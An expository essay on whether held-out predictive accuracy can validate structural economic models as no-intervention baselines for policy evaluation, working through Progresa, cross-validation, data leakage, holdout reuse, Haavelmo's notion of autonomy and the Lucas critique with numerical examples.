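# Whether out-of-sample predictive accuracy can validate a structural model as a counterfactual baseline for policy evaluation

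## Forecasts, structural models and no-intervention baselines

The effect of a policy is the difference between the outcome with the policy and the outcome the same people would have had without it. Nobody can observe this second outcome, the no-intervention baseline, for people the policy reached, so analysts have to construct it, often with a model. A common defence of such a model is that it predicts well on data not used to fit it. Econometricians have disagreed since at least the 1970s about how strong this defence is.

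### A school subsidy and its missing half

In 1997 the Mexican government began Progresa, a programme that pays poor rural families whose children go to school. Todd and Wolpin (2003) describe its terms in *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model*. To qualify, a child must attend at least 85% of school days. The payment varies with the child's grade, is largest in junior secondary school (grades 7 to 9) and is slightly higher for girls. Counting some aid that does not depend on schooling, the average family receives US$55 a month, about a quarter of its income.

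If a 13-year-old girl's family receives the subsidy, its effect on her attendance is Y(1) − Y(0), where Y(1) is her attendance with the subsidy and Y(0) is her attendance without it. School records contain Y(1), but no record contains Y(0). Without the subsidy, she might have gone to school anyway, in which case it had no effect on her attendance, or she might have gone out to work. Heckman (2008), in *Econometric Causality*, calls this the evaluation problem: an analyst observes each person in only one of the possible states at a time. Surveying more subsidised children does not help, because it adds only values of Y(1).

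Progresa's designers randomly assigned 506 villages, 320 to take part and 186 to serve as controls, and families in the control villages received no benefits during the three years that the surveys cover. Because assignment was random, average attendance in the control villages can be used to estimate the average Y(0) in the participating villages, although, as Heckman points out, any particular girl's Y(0) remains unknown. Many policies have no comparable control group. A national tax reform, for example, reaches everyone at once, so an analyst who wants a baseline for it has to rely on data from earlier periods, theory, or both.

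### Four terms

A *structural model* is a model whose parameters are meant to stay the same when the policy changes, so that an analyst can solve it under policies other than the one observed. In *Structural Models*, Galiani and Pantano (2021) take this sense of "structural" from Marschak (1953) and Hurwicz (1962). In the subsidy case, the parameters might describe how parents weigh a child's schooling against the wages the child could earn. A payment changes what the family gains from school but should not change those weights. Todd and Wolpin built a model of this type, in which a married couple decides when to have children and how each child divides its time between school and work.

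A *policy regime* is the set of rules and incentives in force during the period a dataset covers. The regime for families in the 320 villages changed in the autumn of 1998, when payments began.

An *endogenous variable* is an explanatory variable that correlates with the unobserved causes of the outcome. Most but not all eligible families joined Progresa. If more ambitious parents were more likely to join, receipt of the subsidy is endogenous, because their children would have attended school more even without it. Galiani and Pantano use "endogenous" in another common sense, for any choice or outcome that the model determines.

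A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the same kind, combined with the stated assumptions, would allow only one value for it. Records of unsubsidised families do not by themselves identify the response to a subsidy, because the subsidy is zero in every record.

Todd and Wolpin nevertheless estimated their model only on families who had received no subsidy. They relied on variation in children's wages, which are part of the cost of going to school. Let y be the family's other income, w the wage the child could earn and b the subsidy. A subsidised family has y + b to spend if the child goes to school and y + w if the child works. An unsubsidised family with other income of y + b, whose child could earn w − b, faces the same two amounts. So a family with an income of 100 pesos, a child's wage of 40 and a subsidy of 15 should behave like an unsubsidised family with an income of 115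 and a child's wage of 25, because each has 115 if the child goes to school and 140 if the child works. With data on enough unsubsidised families, an analyst can predict how families would respond to the subsidy from the choices of unsubsidised families who face the same amounts. Todd and Wolpin (2020), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, set out this argument for a welfare benefit, and it also applies to a school subsidy. The argument requires that preferences do not depend on the programme, and that unobserved differences in preferences are independent of the observed incomes and wages.

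The same survey gives an example in which the method fails. Suppose that people dislike the stigma of accepting a benefit. No one in the control group has experienced that stigma, so the control data are compatible with a stigma of any size, and the response to the programme is no longer identified. The 2003 model had a related limit. Todd and Wolpin used no data from after the programme began, so they could not let parents value subsidy money differently from a child's earnings. If parents do value the two differently, a model can match unsubsidised families very closely and still mispredict the subsidy's effect.

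### Forecasts and counterfactuals

A forecast describes what will happen, while a counterfactual baseline describes what would have happened under another policy. The two can require different knowledge, and *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy* (Grossman, 1984) gives a small example in which they do.

Let y be the number of engineers who graduate in a year and x the net cost of studying engineering. Students respond to the cost now and to the cost they expect next year:

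yₜ₊₁ = a₀ + a₁E(xₜ₊₁) − a₂xₜ + eₜ₊₁

A high cost today deters them. A high expected cost next year makes them enrol sooner, though this pull is weaker, so a₂ is larger than a₁. The term e is chance. The policy regime consists of a normal cost b, around which the actual cost varies at random from year to year. Students know b, so the cost they expect is always b, and the equation shrinks to

yₜ₊₁ = A − a₂xₜ + eₜ₊₁, where A = a₀ + a₁b.

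A regression of graduates on costs recovers A and a₂, which are all a forecaster needs while the regime lasts. It does not recover a₁, because A combines a₁ with a₀.

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 10, A is 100 and a₂ is 3. One economist believes that a₁ is 1 and a₀ is 90; another believes that a₁ is 2 and a₀ is 80. Both get A = 100, and their forecasts agree in every year. But if the normal cost had been 11 all along, two fewer engineers would have graduated each year according to the first economist, and one fewer according to the second. More data from the years when b was 10 cannot show who is right, because a₁ is not identified. Outside knowledge could, such as a theory of student behaviour that ties a₀, a₁ and a₂ together, and a structural model is meant to supply such knowledge.

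Grossman also distinguishes between what would be happening if a different regime had always been in place and what will happen if the regime changes. An answer to one question is not necessarily an answer to the other, because people who know that rules can change take that possibility into account.

### Two ways to build a baseline

To construct a *forecast baseline*, an analyst fits a model to data from before the intervention and projects it forward. The effect is the observed outcome minus the projection. For Progresa, this would mean using a village's attendance up to the summer of 1998 to project its attendance in 1999, then subtracting that projection from the actual figure. The calculation need not account for parents' motives.

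Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2026) explain in *Identifying Treatment and Spillover Effects with Control-Based and Forecast-Based Counterfactuals* that a forecast baseline needs no comparison group untouched by the policy, which helps when effects spill over from one place to the next. However, the outcome without the policy has to be stable enough over time to be predictable, and they warn that this may be hard to sustain for long-term effects. For example, the subsidy would look like a failure if a bad harvest in 1999 sent children into the fields, or like a success if a new secondary school opened nearby. The data from before the policy must also be free of its influence, but parents who hear about the payments a year ahead may already be keeping their children in school.

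If the aim is to estimate an average effect, a forecast's lack of bias matters more than its accuracy. Botosaru, Giacomini and Weidner (2023), in *Forecasted Treatment Effects*, forecast each unit's outcome without the policy from a short run of earlier data and then average over units. They stress that the forecasts should be unbiased. Even small errors bias the average if they are in the same direction, while large errors that cancel across units do it little harm.

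For a *simulated baseline*, the analyst estimates a structural model and solves it with the policy removed. The estimated effect is the outcome with the policy minus the simulated outcome. The bad harvest is less of a problem here if the model includes family income, because the analyst can keep the harvest in the simulation and remove only the subsidy. But the model has to capture correctly how parents respond to the subsidy. If it exaggerates their response to money, simulated attendance without the subsidy will be too low, and the estimated effect will include children who would have attended school anyway.

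Getting that response right is hard. Celli and colleagues note that it depends on behavioural assumptions, the mathematical form of the equations and the restrictions that identify the parameters. According to Galiani and Pantano, a researcher using the traditional structural approach also assumes that the family's goal is known and that the family finds the best way to reach it.

Todd and Wolpin worked in the opposite direction, adding a subsidy to a model of families who had none, but their model had to meet the same requirement. Once they had estimated it, they could also simulate halving the payment, doubling it, or replacing it with a bonus for finishing junior secondary school. A forecast baseline cannot answer those questions because there is no observed outcome from which to subtract the projection. Heckman makes a similar distinction between evaluating a past intervention and the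 harder problems of applying its results to a new setting and predicting the effects of an untried policy.

The same structural model can produce both kinds of baseline. An economist can get a forecast baseline by projecting the model forward from just before a reform, or a simulated baseline by solving it with the reform removed. Evidence that supports the first use may have little bearing on the second.

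### Held-out data from the same regime and from another

Held-out accuracy, or out-of-sample accuracy, is how closely a model predicts data that were not used to estimate it. How to interpret it depends on which data are held out. In a *same-regime holdout*, they come from the same policy regime as the estimation data. Todd and Wolpin would have had one if they had set aside a random tenth of their unsubsidised families. In a *different-regime holdout*, the analyst deliberately chooses data from another policy regime. Todd and Wolpin used this kind when they compared their predictions with data on subsidised families after the autumn of 1998.

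Keane and Wolpin (2005) argue in *Exploring the Usefulness of a Non-Random Holdout Sample for Model Validation* that random subsamples and cross-validation (repeatedly fitting a model on part of the data and scoring it on the rest) check for overfitting, whereas a nonrandom holdout mimics a change of regime. They estimated a model of women's decisions about work, welfare, schooling, marriage and children on data from five American states and held out Texas, where welfare benefits were much lower. They wanted the regimes to differ widely because the further apart they are, the less likely it is that predictions will match behaviour by luck.

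A holdout from a later period is not necessarily of the second sort. Todd and Wolpin recall an earlier test in which a model of young men's occupations, estimated on ages 16 to 26, was used to forecast choices at ages 27 to 44. Occupations follow strong trends with age, and the model had those trends built in, so success in such a test may do little to distinguish a good model from a mediocre one.

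Macroeconomists have begun to build the distinction into benchmarks. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) generates artificial economies from dynamic stochastic general equilibrium models, the structural models that many central banks use. The benchmark has a training set of 5,000 periods under a baseline policy, a test set of 1,000 further periods under the same policy, and a second test set of 1,000 periods under changed policy parameters. A learner gets a separate score on each test set.

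### The inference from accuracy to a baseline

The argument that connects predictive success to a trustworthy baseline has three premises:

1. The model predicts unseen data well.
2. A model that predicts unseen data well has captured how outcomes come about.
3. A model that has captured how outcomes come about gives the right outcome without the policy.

If all three premises hold, the model's no-intervention baseline is right. An analyst can check the first by measurement. The other two depend on what it means to capture how an outcome comes about, which can be read narrowly, as covering only the regime that produced the data, or widely, as covering other regimes too. Both economists in the engineering example have captured how the number of graduates comes about while the normal cost is 10, but at most one has captured how it would come about at 11. The second premise is plausible on the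 narrow reading, but the third can then fail. The wide reading makes the third premise safe but the second doubtful. The narrow reading is often enough for a forecast baseline, because the analyst fits the model to a world without the policy and uses it to predict the same kind of world. A simulated baseline needs the wide reading if the estimation data come from a time when the policy was in force.

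Many researchers rely on some version of this argument. *Exchangeable Gaussian Processes for Staggered-Adoption Policy Evaluation* (2026) compares several specifications on pre-intervention data, selects the one that predicts most accurately, and uses it to estimate the path each treated place would have followed without the intervention. Todd and Wolpin (2020) consider a structural model potentially useful for studying other programme designs if it forecasts a held-out experimental group accurately enough. In *The Digital Twin Counterfactual Framework*, Laudy (2026) explicitly argues that when a computer replica of a person accurately predicts outcomes that can be checked, its predictions of unobservable outcomes become more credible. He adds that this inference requires a separate assumption that the error in the unobserved condition exceeds the error in the observed one by no more than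 some penalty, and he concedes that this assumption can fail without being detected.

Others reject the inference or doubt its foundations. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that the features that make a macroeconomic model good at short-term forecasting are unrelated to its value for comparing policies. Schorfheide and Wolpin, who are structural modelers themselves, raise doubts in *To Hold Out or Not to Hold Out*. They find holding out one arm of an experiment intuitively appealing but "not well grounded", since an ideal Bayesian analysis would use all the data. They justify it on practical grounds, because researchers who can see all the data tend to adjust their models until they fit.

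## What in-sample fit, held-out accuracy and cross-validation measure

Fitting a model to data lowers its error on that data, but some of the improvement disappears when the model predicts new data. For linear regression, statisticians can calculate how much disappears.

### The optimism of in-sample fit

Suppose an analyst uses a regression with p parameters to predict school attendance in n villages. True attendance is a linear function of the village's characteristics plus noise with variance σ². Least squares chooses the parameters that bring the predictions as close as possible to the observed figures, noise included. With p parameters to adjust, it can match the noise in p of the n independent directions in which the noise varies. The expected sum of squared errors is therefore (n − p)σ² rather than nσ², and dividing by n gives

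expected in-sample error = σ²(1 − p/n).

Now suppose the same villages could live through the year again, with the same characteristics but fresh noise. The fresh noise contributes σ² per village. The old noise that the regression absorbed is still in its predictions, where it adds pσ² over all the villages, so

expected error on new outcomes = σ²(1 + p/n).

With 40 villages, 10 parameters and a noise variance of 1, the expected error is 0.75 in-sample and 1.25 on new outcomes. An analyst who knew the true parameters would expect an error of 1 in both cases. Adding ten irrelevant characteristics, for 20 parameters in all, makes the regression overfit more, lowering the in-sample error to 0.5 and raising the error on new outcomes to 1.5. With 40 parameters, the regression fits the data perfectly, and its expected error on new outcomes is 2. *Statistical Significance of the Netflix Challenge*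 (2012) gives formulas for both errors and extends them to smooth nonlinear models in large samples.

The gap between the two errors, 2σ²p/n, is called optimism. *Revisiting Optimism and Model Complexity in the Wake of Overparameterized Machine Learning* (Patil, Du and Tibshirani, 2024) restates a theorem of Bradley Efron's that applies to any fitting procedure, whether or not the model is correct. Under this theorem, optimism equals 2/n times the sum of the covariances between each outcome and its own fitted value. The more each observation pulls its own prediction towards itself, the more in-sample fit overstates the model's accuracy.

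Predicting attendance in new villages is even harder, because their characteristics also differ. If those characteristics are normally distributed, the expected error is σ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)), which is 1.34 in the example.

### Cross-validation step by step

Analysts rarely know σ², and most models are not linear regressions, so they usually estimate the error on new data by holding some data out. K-fold cross-validation does this without giving up any observation for good. With 40 villages and ten folds, it works as follows:

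1. Divide the villages at random into ten folds of four.
2. Set the first fold aside, fit the regression to the other 36 villages, and record its squared errors on the four.
3. Do the same for each of the other nine folds, so that every village has one prediction from a model fitted without it.
4. Average the 40 squared errors.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, define the quantity this average estimates as the expected error on one held-out observation when the model is fitted to a given number of others, all of them independent draws from a single population. In the example, the model is fitted to 36 villages rather than 40, so the expected score is 1.40 rather than 1.34. They also prove that, for a given training size, K-fold has the smallest possible variance to a first approximation, because it holds out every observation equally often. Repeated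 random splits hold out some villages more often than others, which adds noise.

A cross-validation score describes a fitting method more than any one fitted model. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that it estimates the average error of models fitted to many samples from the same population. For least squares with normal noise, they prove that once the inputs are fixed, the score is statistically independent of the true error of the analyst's fitted model, so it can't show whether an unlucky sample has produced poor parameter estimates. This matters for policy evaluation because the analyst builds the baseline from one fitted model.

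The usual margins of error around a cross-validation score can also be much too narrow. Bates and colleagues simulated a problem with 90 observations and 1,000 candidate predictors, of which four mattered. Intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time. The usual formula treats the recorded errors as independent, but they are correlated because each observation serves both to train and to test models.

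### Rolling the forecast origin

Random folds suit data without a time order. In a time series, they let an analyst fit a model to 2015 and 2017 and test it on 2016, which is easier than forecasting. Rolling-origin evaluation keeps the time order. The analyst fits the model to data up to some date, the origin, forecasts the next h periods and records the errors. The analyst then moves the origin forward one period, refits the model and repeats the process until the data run out. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, recommends a rolling origin over a single fixed one because it tests the model under varied conditions, such as different seasons and trends.

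Testing forecasts from a single origin can produce the wrong ranking of models. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting* (2026), a study of air pollution, the machine-learning method XGBoost looked strong at short horizons on a single split of the data. Under rolling-origin evaluation, a conventional seasonal time-series model beat it at all seven forecast horizons.

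If the analyst wants the effect of a subsidy over its first twelve months, the baseline has to stay accurate for twelve months without any new data, so accuracy one month ahead (h = 1) is the wrong test. Suppose attendance follows a random walk whose monthly steps have a variance of 1. Even the best possible forecast then has an error variance of 1 after one month and 12 after a year. SAS's *Rob Hyndman on time series cross validation* (2016), a blog post about the statistician's method, recommends a test period at least as long as the horizon the forecaster needs.

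Long forecast horizons leave few test periods that don't overlap. With 48 months of attendance records, a first origin at month 24 and a horizon of twelve months, there are 13 origins but only two non-overlapping test periods. *4Cast Lab* (2026), which describes a forecasting application, notes that overlapping forecasts have correlated errors even when the forecasts are as good as possible. Thirteen similar scores are therefore much weaker evidence than thirteen independent ones. The paper also warns that when a model predicts the outcome h periods ahead directly from today's data, the last h − 1 rows of its training data contain outcomes that nobody would yet have observed when making the first test forecast. Analysts have to delete those rows, which the application does only on request.

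### Leaks in panel data

Many policy evaluations use panel data, which follow the same units, such as counties, over several periods. *On the (Mis)Use of Machine Learning with Panel Data* (Cerqua, Letta and Pinto, 2024) examines what happens when researchers split such data into training and test sets at random, as most software does by default. One county's record for 2012 may land in the test set while its records for 2011 and 2013 land in the training set. The model can then estimate the 2012 figure by interpolating between those years. It can also learn about a shock that hit every county in 2012 from the other counties' records for that year. Both are forms of data leakage, which means training a model on information that would not be available when it makes real predictions.

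How much leakage matters depends on the purpose of the model, as this summary of their advice shows.

| How the analyst splits the data | What training and test sets share | Suitable purpose |
|---|---|---|
| County-years at random | Counties and years | None |
| Counties at random | Years | Estimating outcomes for counties without data |
| Whole states at random | Years | The same, when neighbouring counties are alike |
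| Earlier years against later years | Counties | Forecasting the same counties |

A forecast baseline projects the same places into later periods, so it should be tested with the split by time. Cerqua and colleagues add that a forecasting model should use only predictors from earlier periods. In a baseline, later predictors can also include the effect of the policy being evaluated. For example, if a school subsidy reduces child labour, a baseline that uses child-labour figures from after the subsidy began will already contain part of the subsidy's effect.

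To measure the effect of leakage, Cerqua and colleagues ran 480 models on data from 3,058 American counties between 2000 and 2019. One task was to predict whether a county's income per head would fall in a given year. They scored each model by the probability that it ranked a county-year with a fall above one without, so guessing scores 0.5. Random forests, which average many decision trees, scored 0.759 on average with leakage and 0.708 without. In 2009, the year of the Great Recession, they averaged 0.692 with leakage and 0.442 without, which is worse than guessing. According to Cerqua and colleagues, if a model predicts well just after such a break, the most likely explanation is leakage.

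They also checked nine recent studies that apply machine learning to panel data for policy purposes. None of the nine mentions data leakage by name, and only one explains in detail how its authors guarded against it.

### How repeated use wears out a holdout

Even a clean holdout becomes a less reliable test each time an analyst consults it and then revises the model. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) point out in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* that reusing a holdout this way can easily overfit the model to it.

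*Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (2019) gives formulas for the number of test observations needed to estimate the error rates of T models to within ε, with a probability of at least 1 − δ that all T estimates are that accurate. If the analyst chooses all the models in advance, one test set of ln(2T/δ)/(2ε²) observations is enough. For 20 models, a margin of five percentage points and a probability of 95%, that is about 1,340 observations. If each model depends on the score of the one before, the guarantee fails. The simplest remedy is a fresh test set for every model, which takes about 26,700 observations in total. Dwork and colleagues offer a method for reusing a holdout safely that needs fewer observations and is based on techniques from data privacy. An economist with a single country's quarterly history cannot collect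 fresh test sets.

Cross-validation has the same weakness when analysts use it to choose a model and then report that model's cross-validation error. *A bias correction for the minimum error rate in cross-validation* (Tibshirani and Tibshirani, 2009) shows that the lowest error among the candidates tends to understate the true error. For example, suppose that ten models all have a true error of 1.3, and that their measured errors are independent and normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of the ten measured errors will then average about 1.15.

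### What the score estimates

With clean splits and a fresh holdout, all these procedures estimate the same kind of quantity. For squared errors it is

E_P[(Y − f(X))²],

where f(X) is the model's prediction from the inputs X, Y is the outcome, and P is the process that generated the held-out data. To calculate the score, an analyst needs data, a model, a measure of error and a rule for splitting the data. Nothing in the procedure refers to another policy. The two economists in the engineering example, who make the same forecasts but disagree about a change in the normal cost, would receive identical scores on every fold.

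For a forecast baseline, P is the world before the policy, so the score is relevant to the extent that the relationships in the data stay stable afterwards. Analysts can look for instability by using placebo dates, which are fake intervention dates set before the real one. If a simulated baseline uses data from families who were receiving a subsidy, P is the world with the subsidy, not the one the analyst wants to simulate.

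The mistakes that matter most for a baseline can also have little effect on squared error. Suppose village attendance varies unpredictably with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and a forecast is 2 points too low everywhere. The bias raises the root-mean-square error from 10 points to 10.2, a difference too small to detect in most holdout samples. But it adds 2 points to the estimated effect of the policy, so an analyst would report a true effect of 4 points as 6.

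Comparison groups help with some errors of this kind. Cerqua (2026), in *Looking Forward to Constructing Better Causal Comparisons*, studies a method that forecasts outcomes without the policy, then uses those forecasts to choose comparison units for the places the policy reached. The error in the estimated effect combines the difference between the two groups' average forecasts and the difference between their average forecast errors. Forecasting errors of any size cancel out if they are the same in both groups, but not if they affect only the group with the policy. Cerqua concludes that neither predictive accuracy nor similar forecasts for the two groups guarantee identification.

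### How often the best forecaster is the true model

Researchers also use held-out accuracy to choose between models, sometimes in the hope of finding the one that generated the data. Costantini and Kunst (2018), in *On Using Predictive-ability Tests in the Selection of Time-series Prediction Models*, tested this with simulated series for which they knew the right answer. Their simplest contest was between two models:

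xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + eₜ and xₜ = φxₜ₋₁ + eₜ − θeₜ₋₁.

Costantini and Kunst compared two time-series models. In the first, this period's value depends on last period's value and a new shock. In the second, larger model, it also depends directly on last period's shock. For simulated series of 50 or 100 periods, they used each model to forecast the second half one step at a time, then selected the model with the lower mean squared error. When the smaller model had generated the data, they selected the larger one about 15% to 20% of the time.

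More data would not necessarily fix this. Costantini and Kunst cite theoretical results showing that, as a series grows, the procedure still chooses needlessly large models too often if the test period remains a fixed share of the series. It eventually finds the true model if the test period comes to cover nearly the whole series and the true model is among the candidates.

The opposite mistake is more troubling for policy work. Over a sizeable range of values of φ and θ, the smaller model forecast better even though the larger one was true. In the regression formula, each extra parameter adds σ²/n to the expected error on new outcomes, or 0.025 in the example with 40 villages, so leaving out a real influence improves the forecasts if the omission adds less error than that. The response to a policy can easily be such an influence. If a subsidy barely varied in the data, its coefficient contributes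 almost nothing to the forecasts, and choosing a model by accuracy may favour one that omits the subsidy and so implies that removing it changes nothing.

Comparing models on held-out data also produces a winner when every candidate is wrong. In another experiment, Costantini and Kunst generated data from a nonlinear model of American output growth, with different equations for recessions and expansions, and compared two families of linear models. With 100 observations, the holdout comparison selected the simpler family in 697 of 1,000 trials. The average squared errors of the two families differed by less than 2%.

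### Specification search and the case for withholding data

Besides the number of lags, a structural modeller can adjust many things, such as the form of the family's preferences or the number of unobserved characteristics. Schorfheide and Wolpin call it data mining when a modeller makes such changes to improve the fit. Before they can justify holdouts as a guard against data mining, they have to answer the Bayesian objection to holdouts.

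A Bayesian with two candidate models gives each a prior probability and then updates it using the model's marginal likelihood, which is the probability the model assigned to the observed data, averaged over the prior distribution of its parameters. Under squared loss, the best forecast is the average of the two models' forecasts, weighted by the updated probabilities, and any other forecast increases the expected loss by the square of its distance from this one. Withholding data can only move the forecast away from the best one. The Bayesian also does not need a holdout to guard against overfitting, because the marginal likelihood penalises complexity. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible datasets, so it assigns less to the one that occurred.

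Schorfheide and Wolpin accept this argument for an analyst who works alone and honestly. They then divide the work between a policymaker and two modellers. The policymaker has run an experiment with one level of school subsidy and wants to know what a higher level would do. The experiment alone cannot answer that, so the policymaker hires the modellers, each of whom has a structural model of the form

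y = θx + θs + u,

where y is attendance, s the subsidy, x a family characteristic and u noise. The models differ in which characteristic they use. The restriction that x and s share the coefficient θ plays the part that wages played in Todd and Wolpin's model: it lets a modeller learn about the subsidy from differences between families who receive none.

If the modellers see all the data and their pay rises with the marginal likelihood they report, they have a reason to cheat by giving x and s separate coefficients and centring the prior distribution on the values that fit best. Under a mild condition, this raises the reported marginal likelihood. The complexity penalty does not prevent it, because the penalty is calculated as if the modeller had chosen the final specification before seeing the data. It does not adjust for versions the modeller tried and dropped, or for a prior taken from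 the outcomes it is supposed to predict. The policymaker also loses what the modellers were hired to provide, because without the shared coefficient, their estimates of the subsidy's effect come close to the difference in attendance between the treatment and control groups, which the policymaker could have calculated alone.

Under the alternative arrangement, the policymaker withholds some of the outcomes and asks each modeller for a probability distribution over the experiment's estimated effect. The policymaker pays each modeller according to the logarithm of the probability density they gave to the actual result, so modellers expect to earn most by reporting what they believe. The policymaker uses the predictions only to weigh the two models, then releases the withheld outcomes so that the modellers can re-estimate θ on the full sample.

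Schorfheide and Wolpin simulated both arrangements with 1,000 families, half of them subsidised, and a policymaker who was considering doubling the subsidy. They measured how much worse the policymaker's predictions were than the ideal Bayesian ones. This loss was substantially larger without a holdout, and smallest when the policymaker withheld half the sample and gave the modellers only the treatment group or only the control group. The modellers could not estimate θ well from much less data, and a much smaller holdout had too few outcomes to tell the models apart. A holdout that mixed the two groups helped less, since modellers who have outcomes from both groups already know something about the outcomes they are asked to predict. When the true effect was large, the policymaker identified the better-supported model almost every time with the best one-group holdout and about 85% of the time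 with the best mixed one.

Withholding one group creates a holdout from a different regime, but the argument for it here is mainly about incentives, since modellers cannot tailor a model to outcomes they have not seen. Schorfheide and Wolpin had earlier discussed holdouts in time-series analysis and macroeconomics in a short 2012 article.

The result assumes that the models are linear regressions with normal noise, that data mining takes one particular form, and that neither modeller's pay depends on what the other does. Schorfheide and Wolpin acknowledge that real structural models are far more complicated and that the size of the benefit varies with the numbers they chose. A more important assumption for validation is that one of the two models generated the data, so the holdout helps the policymaker choose between a right model and a wrong one. If both were wrong, the model that better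 predicted the effect of the existing subsidy would still score higher on the holdout, but it might not better predict the effect of a subsidy twice as large.

The modellers must also have no access to the withheld outcomes. Schorfheide and Wolpin knew of no policymaker who had used a holdout in this way. In the few studies of experiments that did use one, the researchers chose the holdout themselves and had both groups' data, so the result applies only if they worked as though they had no access to the withheld outcomes.

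## Why models that forecast equally well can disagree about policy

### Haavelmo's car

In *The Probability Approach in Econometrics*, Haavelmo (1944) gives an early account of how a relation can forecast well and still be no guide to the effects of a change. He imagines a series of speed tests with a car on a flat, dry road. The tests might yield a very accurate relation between the pressure on the gas pedal and the car's top speed, and a driver could use it to hold any given speed. But the relation contains no information about how the engine works, and it can fail as soon as any working part changes.

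A simplified version shows why. Suppose that the engine pushes with a force of e for each centimetre of pedal, and that the road and the air resist with a force of r for each km/h of speed. The car reaches its top speed when the forces balance, so

speed = (e/r) × pedal.

If the tests show 30 km/h per centimetre, e could be 60 and r 2, or e could be 30 and r 1. Both pairs forecast every further test on this road equally well. But on a muddy road that adds 1 to r, the car reaches 20 km/h per centimetre if e is 60 and only 15 if e is 30.

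Haavelmo says that such a relation has little autonomy, a term he took from the economist Ragnar Frisch. He considers all the structures an economy might have in any practically conceivable situation, and calls a relation more autonomous the more of them it holds in. The laws of friction are highly autonomous because they hold whatever happens to the engine. A relation that combines several others, such as the one between pedal and speed, is usually less autonomous than any of them and never more so. An analyst needs factual knowledge as well as mathematics to identify the basic relations, since infinitely many systems of equations can be derived from the same starting point. Haavelmo calls the construction of autonomous relations an art.

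He distinguishes autonomy from persistence. A relation is persistent if it has held through the changes that actually occurred, and autonomous if it would hold through changes that might occur. Held-out accuracy measures persistence. Economic relations are often persistent without being autonomous, because a factor that could strongly affect an outcome may have barely varied in the data and so had little effect there. Researchers can then fit the data well with fewer variables than theory suggests, so they drop the rest. The simplified relation breaks down when one of the dropped factors changes.

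### The Lucas critique in numbers

In the car example, the structure changes for reasons unrelated to the driver. Lucas argued that a change in economic policy itself changes the structure, because people's decisions depend on the policy they expect.

One of Lucas's examples concerns inflation and output. A supplier sees the price in its own market but not the general price level. When its price rises, it has reason to produce more only if demand for its product has grown, but it can't tell whether that has happened or all prices have risen. Suppliers allow for the inflation they expected and respond to the rest, so total output departs from its normal level only when the general price level differs from what they expected.

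The arithmetic is simpler with money growth in place of prices. Let y be output in per cent above normal, g the growth of the money supply in per cent and gᵉ the growth that people expect:

y = 0.5(g − gᵉ) + e,

where e is unpredictable noise. Suppose that the central bank has let money grow by 2% a year on average, with some random variation, and that people know this. Then gᵉ is 2, and the equation becomes

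y = −1 + 0.5g + e.

An economist who regresses output on money growth recovers the −1 and the 0.5. The regression's errors are pure noise, so no other model can predict output from money growth more accurately, whether the economist tests the predictions with random folds or a rolling origin, and however long the regime lasts.

Now the bank announces that money will grow by 6% a year on average. The regression predicts average output of −1 + 0.5 × 6 = 2, a permanent gain of 2%. But people now expect 6%, so the true relation becomes y = −3 + 0.5g + e, and average output is 0. The slope is still correct, but the intercept has changed because it depends on expected money growth.

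In Lucas's own version, the slope can change too. It equals βτ²/(σ² + τ²), where β is how strongly suppliers would respond to a relative price they were sure of, τ² is the variance of prices across markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level around its expected value. If all three are 1, the slope is 0.5. A policy that triples σ² lowers the slope to 0.25, because suppliers have more reason to attribute a higher price to inflation.

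How much harm this does depends on the kind of baseline. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the effect of the switch to 6% and fits the regression to data from the 2% regime. At g = 2, the regression gives a forecast baseline of 0. Observed output after the switch also averages 0, so the analyst correctly estimates an effect of 0. Now suppose another analyst has data only from after the switch. A regression on those data gives y = −3 + 0.5g, which also predicts as well as possible within its regime. To simulate a baseline without the policy, this analyst sets g = 2 and gets −2, and so wrongly estimates that the policy raised output by 2%.

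Testing the regression on data from after a policy change would reveal the problem, but not necessarily at once. If the bank raises money growth without announcing it, people go on expecting 2% for a while, and output rises by about 2%, as the regression predicts. The gain disappears as expectations adjust. Lucas saw this pattern in the inflation of his own time. Econometric equations for inflation and unemployment roughly forecast its initial phase but missed the adverse shift in the relationship between the two that followed.

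The errors can be large. Lucas examined a 1967 study of investment tax credits by Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson, who treated every tax change as permanent. A firm that expects a credit to disappear next year has a reason to buy equipment now, so a temporary credit stimulates more investment than a permanent one. Using the study's figures for the cost of capital (14%) and depreciation (15%), Lucas calculated that a frequent but always short-lived credit would raise the desired stock of capital about seven times as much as a permanent one. The ratio was about 4.5 for a credit that is absent five years on average and then lasts one. He expected more realistic delays in investment to reduce this ratio somewhat.

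### What Lucas said about forecasting

Lucas explained why the forecasting success of the large macroeconomic models of the early 1970s, which he did not deny, had seemed to be evidence that their policy simulations were reliable. In the standard theory, a model's parameters stay the same under any policy. If so, small errors in short-term forecasts imply that long-term simulations are reliable too.

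However, forecasters did not behave as if the parameters were fixed. They rarely used data from before 1947, they re-estimated their equations often, and they adjusted intercepts when recent errors had all gone in one direction. Lucas thought that a model with drifting parameters described this practice better:

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + ξₜ₊₁,

where θ is a parameter and ξ is a random step. If each quarterly step has a variance of v, the parameter's expected squared distance from today's value is v after one quarter and 40v after ten years, and it keeps growing. A forecaster who keeps updating θ can predict the next quarter well while having almost no idea of what a policy would do in the long run. Lucas concluded that the models' short-term forecasting ability "provides no evidence of the accuracy to be expected from simulations" of alternative policies.

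This claim applies to models that leave out expectations. Lucas thought economists could predict the effects of a new policy if it was a rule that the public understood, provided they knew how people's decisions depended on the rule. In the money example, it is enough to know that y = 0.5(g − gᵉ) + e. Lucas saw no prospect of predicting responses to arbitrary, unannounced decisions.

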